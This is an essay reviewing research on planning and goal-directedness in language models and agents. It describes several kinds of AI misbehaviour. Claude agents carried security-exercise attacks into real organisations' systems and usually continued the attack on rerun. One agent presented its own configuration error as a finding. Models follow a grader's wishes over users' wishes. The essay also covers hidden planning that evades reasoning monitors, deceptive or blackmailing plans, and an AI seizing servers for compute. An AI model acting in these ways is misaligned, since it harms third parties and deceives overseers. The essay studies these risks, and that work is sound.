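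In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning at a given scale if information about text of that length can be decoded before the model writes it. They decoded the next paragraph from a 3-billion-parameter model's activity at the preceding paragraph break. Their reconstructions resembled the real paragraph about as closely as a guess by a model shown the paragraph's first five tokens. In another model, Gemma 2 9B, they found little trace of the next paragraph's topic until the paragraph break.

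Hanna and Ameisen object that this definition is too generous. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many future numbers, although continuing the series takes no planning. The objection seems right, and the same problem came up with recordings of rats' brains. Decoding can still suggest where to intervene and put a rough limit on planning, although a plan might be there in a form the probe can't read.

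The planning horizons found so far are short. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models as they wrote out their reasoning on a problem. For the next two tokens, a probe's five best guesses included the right token more than half the time. The probe could predict further ahead only in tasks whose written solutions follow a regular pattern, as the example of even numbers would lead us to expect.

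In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories, which they divided into 23,355 events. They labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes predicted these labels better than a baseline for at least four events ahead. But an attentive reader can often guess what kind of thing will happen next, so the researchers also trained predictors that had only the text so far. The probes clearly beat these predictors only for the next event.

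Jung and colleagues then pushed one model, OLMo, towards or away from events involving relationships, and the proportion of such events changed as intended when the push was strong. The same method failed on Gemma, although probes had predicted the next event in its stories at least as well as in OLMo's. The OLMo result isn't evidence that the model had planned its stories, because the researchers applied the push at every token, so it could have influenced each event as it came up.

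### Plans that change and answers that come first

A model's early activity can also be a poor guide to its later text. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that a prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text a model produces itself, so the model is less certain what should follow and relies more on its general expectations. As its own text accumulates, they suggest, the model becomes more certain and its plan shifts.

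In one experiment, two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, received 64 numbers drawn at random around a hidden average and had to continue the list. When the hidden average was 10, Llama's first number averaged about −2 after the random numbers and about 9 after 64 numbers it had produced earlier. This fits the theory, but the other results are weaker. When the hidden average was −30, Llama started further from it after its own numbers than after the random ones, and for Qwen none of the seven differences was statistically significant.

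Yan and colleagues also asked the models for 60 random guesses of people's heights. Probes predicted the later guesses much better than the early ones, which they interpret as the plan becoming more stable. But the models always chose the most probable next token, which often makes them repeat themselves. A repetitive list would be easy to predict for the same reason a list of even numbers is.

Another problem is that a model can settle on an answer too early. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged a model towards a wrong answer and it wrote reasoning that led there. A reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its 2025 research, compared this with the couplets. In both cases the model picks an endpoint first, whether a rhyme or a number, and then writes the line or steps that reach it. If the comparison holds, the same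 ability that improves a poem can make an explanation misleading.

### A system that only writes plans

Choosing words that lead to "rabbit" is very different from choosing actions that lead to a result in the world. But a model can also write a plan for someone else to follow, and Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how different such a model would be from an agent. Ngo imagined a system that takes a goal and a situation, real or hypothetical, and outputs a plan for reaching the goal. He thought this was different from an agent that pursues goals in its actual situation.

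Yudkowsky replied that a planning system that isn't consequentialist would be like water that isn't wet. In his view the work itself is consequentialist, whoever or whatever does it, because a plan is a path to a particular outcome. He accepted that Ngo's planner would be noticeably less dangerous than an agent, but said that it could produce dangerous plans, without any change inside it, if somebody gave it a description of the real world. He located the danger in "the structure of planning" and not in whether the system cares about reality. Soares pointed out that some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that the two differ, but said that changing one line of code would turn the planner into the dangerous kind of system.

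A satnav shows what Ngo gets right. It is consequentialist in choosing routes but not in choosing what to tell the driver. It predicts how long each route will take and picks the fastest, and if the driver ignores it, it calculates a new route. A system with the goal of getting her to her destination might exaggerate the traffic on the road she prefers. To do that, it would have to forecast how its messages would affect her, while the satnav forecasts only what happens if she follows the route.

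An experimenter could test for this difference by telling a plan-writing AI that its readers reject any plan that mentions the cost, then checking whether it starts to leave the cost out. Training could also turn one kind of system into the other. If people reward the plans they like, the system may learn to write plans that win approval, whether or not they are good. Ngo and Yudkowsky both recognised this problem.

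Yudkowsky is right that a plan can do the same harm whoever carries it out. A plan for draining a reservoir could flood a village even if the planner had no wish to drain anything. His claim that the work itself is consequentialist is less helpful for deciding what counts as an agent. A spider's web does the work of catching flies, but his own definition on Arbital excludes it.

### The perfect predictor

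In a blog post about the debate, Alexander offered a thought experiment that supports Yudkowsky. Suppose a text predictor like GPT-3 were infinitely good at prediction. Given the opening of a paper that solves AI safety, it would write the rest, and it would seem to be a useful tool with no goals of its own. But if it were asked to continue a description of what a malevolent superintelligence did in our present situation, it could predict every action correctly only if it contained an accurate model of such an agent. Connecting that model to something that can act would produce the agent.

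The argument shows that a good enough predictor isn't guaranteed to be safe just because it only predicts text. Yudkowsky had made a related point to Ngo, that predicting text about deep reasoning may require the ability to do that reasoning. But a system can model an agent without having its goals, as a crime writer can work out how a murderer would hide a body without wanting to kill anyone. The thought experiment also assumes that the best continuation is what a real superintelligence would do. A predictor trained on human writing might do better by predicting what a human author would make up, since people wrote all the stories about superintelligences in its training data.

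Experiments on latent planning measure how far ahead a model plans its own text, not how far into the future the plan in that text reaches. A model could write a plan for the next ten years while planning only a few words ahead, because it can reread each step before writing the next. People do something similar when they work out a long sum on paper. Evidence that a model plans only a few words ahead is therefore no evidence that its written plans are poor.

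How far ahead a model plans internally affects how much people can learn from reading what it writes. If it can prepare only a few words ahead, any long plan has to pass through the written text. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model with strong latent planning could pursue a hidden goal without alerting anyone who monitors its reasoning. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but the largest model in their main experiments had only 14 billion parameters, and planning increased with model size.

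### Whether the danger is in the plans

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a later post written as a dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth, tries to explain why Yudkowsky sees consequentialism everywhere. Its example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth argues that most of the plans that work involve acquiring resources and power, since these help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan picked only for its success is unlikely to respect them. No agent has chosen or carried out a plan yet, so he locates the difficulty in the search for a good one. People could read the plans before using one, but they might have to read a great many and might not recognise the harmful ones.

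Ngo replied in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. His list starts with beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and solving the Riemann hypothesis, and ends with taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it fails for chess, since chess programs win without seizing power. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. He asked what makes curing cancer more like that than like winning at chess.

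Several readers answered that even chess programs are safe only because programmers limit the search to chess moves. One imagined an unrestricted adviser whose best plan is to ask the opposing grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. He had an affair there, and would lose the game for fear of exposure. Ngo agreed that a more agentic system might do better at such tasks, but argued that a system can do a task very well without being that agentic, so training for the task needn't produce a more agentic system.

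This is the better argument about chess, and the couplet experiments slightly support it for poetry, because models can rhyme with very little look-ahead. Wentworth's argument also depends on how the system searches. A language model trained on human writing will mostly produce plans like those people write, which are not a random sample of all the plans that would work. But the more its training rewards plans for succeeding, the less its plans have to resemble ours, and the more his argument applies.

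## Language-model agents: long tasks that cross domains

A language model on its own only writes text. To make an agent, a programmer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and runs it in a loop. The model reads the task, writes out some reasoning and then writes a command. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model then reads everything so far and writes more reasoning and another command, and the loop repeats until the model writes that the task is finished. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents keep notes in files and reread them later.

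Lassiter and Bent point out that AI companies stress different parts of this arrangement. OpenAI focuses on what agents achieve, defining them as systems that independently accomplish tasks for someone, while Anthropic focuses on how they work, defining them as systems in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use. Neither definition mentions forecasts, so a system could be an agent by either definition without being a consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense.

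### Looking ahead in writing

Suppose a charity asks an agent to find out why online donations have fallen. The agent writes that repairing the payment form first may restore donations but won't show whether the form caused the fall, while checking the server's records first will delay the repair by ten minutes but make the cause clear. It then opens the records. The agent has represented the results of two actions, in sentences anyone can read, before taking either.

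A model can look ahead like this even if, like most of the rhyming models, it prepares only a few words ahead internally. An experimenter can also easily change such a forecast. She could edit the agent's sentence to say that somebody has deleted the records, and see whether the agent tries something else. But the forecast may not affect the choice if the model has already settled on a command.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what reasoning changes inside a model. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way through grids of walls one square at a time, and trained probes on its activity before and after it wrote its reasoning. Before the reasoning, the probes could recover a rough map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and several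 of the coming moves. Afterwards, the next move was easier to recover, but the map and the longer plans were harder. This is what we would expect if the model used the reasoning to settle on a move, though decoding a plan doesn't establish that the plan caused the move.

The same experiments included something close to an outcome test. In one maze, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the agent picked it up in only 17% of runs. So its behaviour mostly changed once fetching the key stopped helping. But when it made a wrong move, it moved towards the key 75% of the time.

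Another maze had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% versus 75.5%). Collecting the key resembles a habit, which the model may have learned from text in which keys usually have a use.

The agent also passed an easy same-end test. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance, but larger grids and more walls made it less accurate.

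### How long the tasks are

Real work can take thousands of steps, compared with a few dozen for a maze. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the task fail, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes, it will finish about 90% of the time. Success at long tasks is therefore evidence that an agent can recover when something goes wrong, as the same-end test requires.

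OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished the research tasks that its staff gave them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results by how long each task would take a person:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

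The staff changed which tasks they handed over during those months, so part of the improvement may reflect better delegation. Success also varied widely by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement.

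The research group Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tried agents on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

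A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

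METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had earlier found that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the models' designs useful. The article also notes that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for a new research direction.

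These would be serious weaknesses in an employee, but they are weaker evidence against agency. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require good forecasts, so GPT-6 Astra could have met it even when it set the limit too low. Relying on first attempts is more relevant, because a system that considers only one plan and carries it out isn't comparing outcomes.

### Whether the plans cross domains

Measuring the range of work that agents can do is easier than measuring whether they combine different kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a benchmark of real freelance projects, from architecture to audio. When the benchmark came out, the best agent did 2.5% of the projects at least as well as a paid professional, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. OpenAI's list of jobs that GPT-6 Astra can do on a computer includes updating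 customer records, analysing scientific data and testing a website.

A shop is a better test of whether an agent can combine domains, because its parts depend on each other. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an earlier Claude model that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. To make money, it had to coordinate stock, prices and payments with what customers wanted. It sometimes made up the payment address, so it couldn't receive those payments. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it began to sell metal objects without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them.

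The model connected the right domains, since it treated customers' requests as a reason to buy stock and selling stock as a way to earn money. Its plan failed because it got particular facts wrong. More recent agents complete some plans that cross domains. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The last step depends on knowing who is allowed to decide, which is a fact about the organisation rather than the software.

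The clause about history in the cross-domain test is hard to apply here, because the model has certainly read about shops that buy what customers ask for. But a strict reading would also exclude most human plans. Few people have worked out for themselves that prize money can hire a car, because they grew up hearing about prizes, money and hired cars. An agent can't, however, have read how one company's files, staff and broken pipeline fit together this week. If applying familiar kinds of links to new particulars is enough for people, it should be enough for agents. By that standard current agents pass, though unreliably, and no animal in the experiments described earlier comes close.

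### Having an ability and using it

When an agent does badly, it may be unable to do better or it may not be using the abilities it has. MacDermott's score for goal-directedness doesn't separate these, since it depends on how well the agent does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that does:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

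In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has some error. Suppose choosing at random gives an average tower of 15 cm, and the model would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it could. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores one half. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does the best it can.

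The researchers estimated what the model would achieve with full use of its abilities by testing each ability separately. They asked it to find the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of that size. Other tasks required it to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes there was a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear.

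Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger task, even though the same models took more when measuring was the whole task. Telling a model to try harder helped only a little. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that it reflects the model and not just the task.

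Everitt and colleagues interpret a low score as unwillingness, but it may instead reflect inability, because combining abilities can be a separate ability. Someone who can juggle and can ride a bicycle may be unable to do both at once, however motivated he is. The researchers checked that their score doesn't simply measure how models deteriorate as the text gets longer, but this doesn't rule out other difficulties in combining tasks.

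They also tried a more direct test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Rebuilding is weaker evidence of purpose than it looks. Everitt and colleagues note, in discussing repeated measurements, that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, and an observer can't easily tell this from determination. The digger wasp's forty inspections of her burrow are hard to interpret for the same reason.

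More recent agents have shown the opposite fault. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models pursued the tasks of a security exercise into real organisations' systems because of a mistake in the exercise's setup. The models worked for many hours and tended to discount evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task.

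The incidents are good evidence on the same-end test because the models kept working towards the same result in surroundings nobody had planned for. They also show that an agent can persist while badly misjudging its situation.

### How far an agent will go for a goal

The instructions in those exercises gave the models their goal, and a different prompt would have given the same models a different one. But the prompt doesn't determine which means an agent will consider. Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, the researcher behind the goal-directedness score, discussed this in an unfinished dialogue on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They imagined an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project, which requires it to set objectives, plan towards them and revise its plans. They wanted to know whether it would break into somebody's server to get more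 computing power if it could.

MacDermott thought it might understand how to do this but have no reason to. Gillen first took him to mean a planner with a rule against certain methods. Gillen accepted that such a system could exist and remain stable, though he expected the rules to be as hard to instil as the goals. But MacDermott meant an AI trained on what people do, which might learn to combine human tactics in new ways and never consider taking over servers.

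MacDermott therefore separated how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it uses to plan. A system could choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it had heard. Similarly, a doctor may plan a patient's treatment months ahead but make no plans for her own finances, even though she understands interest rates.

Gillen agreed that weaker systems can have one of the two without the other, but he thought that research requires both. A researcher constantly has to notice that she lacks some piece of knowledge, find it and use it in her plan. An AI that can do original research must have learned to do this in thousands of different settings. It would be strange if it could look up a fact in a library but couldn't use what it already knew about servers. Gillen added that any really new six-month project would contain more than ten steps that are less like the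 AI's training than breaking into a server is. If the AI can manage those steps, it should also be able to break into a server.

MacDermott could not refute this, but he doubted that greater ability must come from more planning. A chess program with excellent stored evaluations plays much better than one with crude evaluations, even if both search in the same way. An AI could likewise become a better researcher by storing better habits. Gillen replied that if the habits together keep the AI on course around new obstacles, they amount to planning, whatever they are made of. Gillen is right by the same-end test, but the look-ahead test would require checking whether the habits include forecasts that affect what the AI does.

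Gillen's argument is convincing about what such an AI could do, but less so about what it would do. MacDermott also wanted to keep this distinction. For example, a historian who can find anything in an archive could look up her colleagues' salaries there, but she usually doesn't.

Anthropic's incidents don't settle the matter in Gillen's favour, because the models were doing security exercises in which breaking into a system was the task, so they didn't have to bring in a method from a distant domain. It would be stronger evidence if an agent broke into a system in the middle of a protein-folding project. It is also unclear whether current agents meet Gillen's condition. Epoch found that they mostly reuse existing ideas, but according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credit the company's coding agent, Codex, with helping to produce key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

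### Seeking reward

An agent's goal may also be something other than completing the task. Companies train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores each attempt. An agent will usually behave the same way whether its goal is to finish the task, please the user or get a high score, because the grader is supposed to reward finished tasks and satisfied users. Behaviour during ordinary training therefore can't show which of these goals an agent has.

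*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) tests whether a model follows the wishes of its grader or those of its users or developers. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. If a model believes, for example, that graders like long answers and users like short ones, the length of its answer shows whose wishes it is following. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often than earlier ones.

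In this unusual outcome test, the experimenters changed what the models believed would earn a reward, then observed the models' behaviour. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards seeking reward. They are weaker evidence about the agents people use, because companies normally give those agents safety training.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in one environment. A trick that works only there can be rewarded 10,000 times, and so can the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the model instead makes 100 attempts in each of 100 environments, each local trick can be rewarded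 only 100 times, while the general strategy can still be rewarded 10,000 times.

Seeking reward is one such strategy, but honest, careful work also scores well on almost every task if the graders are good. When a grader makes a mistake, an agent that seeks reward can exploit it, while an honest agent loses points. Varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking more when graders are wrong more often.

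### Whether planners are ruthless by default

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that a consequentialist will be ruthless unless something prevents it. A system that judges plans only by their results has no reason to avoid a lie that gives a better result. If the charity's agent judges plans only by total donations, it will exaggerate a famine if that would raise more money. Byrnes thinks people mostly behave better than this because they have social instincts, which an AI would lack unless somebody found out how to build them in.

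Today's agents are a poor test of this argument because they learned much of their behaviour by imitating human writing before anyone rewarded them for results. The evidence from them is also mixed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real, which a ruthless planner would have had little reason to do. But when the researchers reran the episode, the model usually continued the attack.

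One reply to Byrnes is that a planner evaluates its own representation of the world, not the world itself, and that representation can include learned concepts such as honesty, loyalty or keeping a promise. The charity's agent could then give a low score to any plan that contains a lie, however much money the plan would raise. Yudkowsky's definition allows this, because it doesn't restrict what an agent's preferences can be about.

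A planner searches for whatever scores well, so if the agent's concept of honesty is slightly wrong, a long enough search may find a plan that fits that concept and still deceives people. For example, a famine appeal might contain only true sentences but place them next to a photograph from a worse famine ten years earlier. The search in Yudkowsky's Minecraft example had the same weakness.

Defenders of the reply argue that any planner that works in the real world must learn not to exploit errors in its own model, so the methods that make it competent might also keep it honest. This seems too hopeful. If the Minecraft program's odd action fails to kill the dragon, the program can use that failure to correct its model. But the misleading photograph brings in the donations just as the agent predicted, so unless a donor notices and complains, nothing will correct the agent's idea of honesty.
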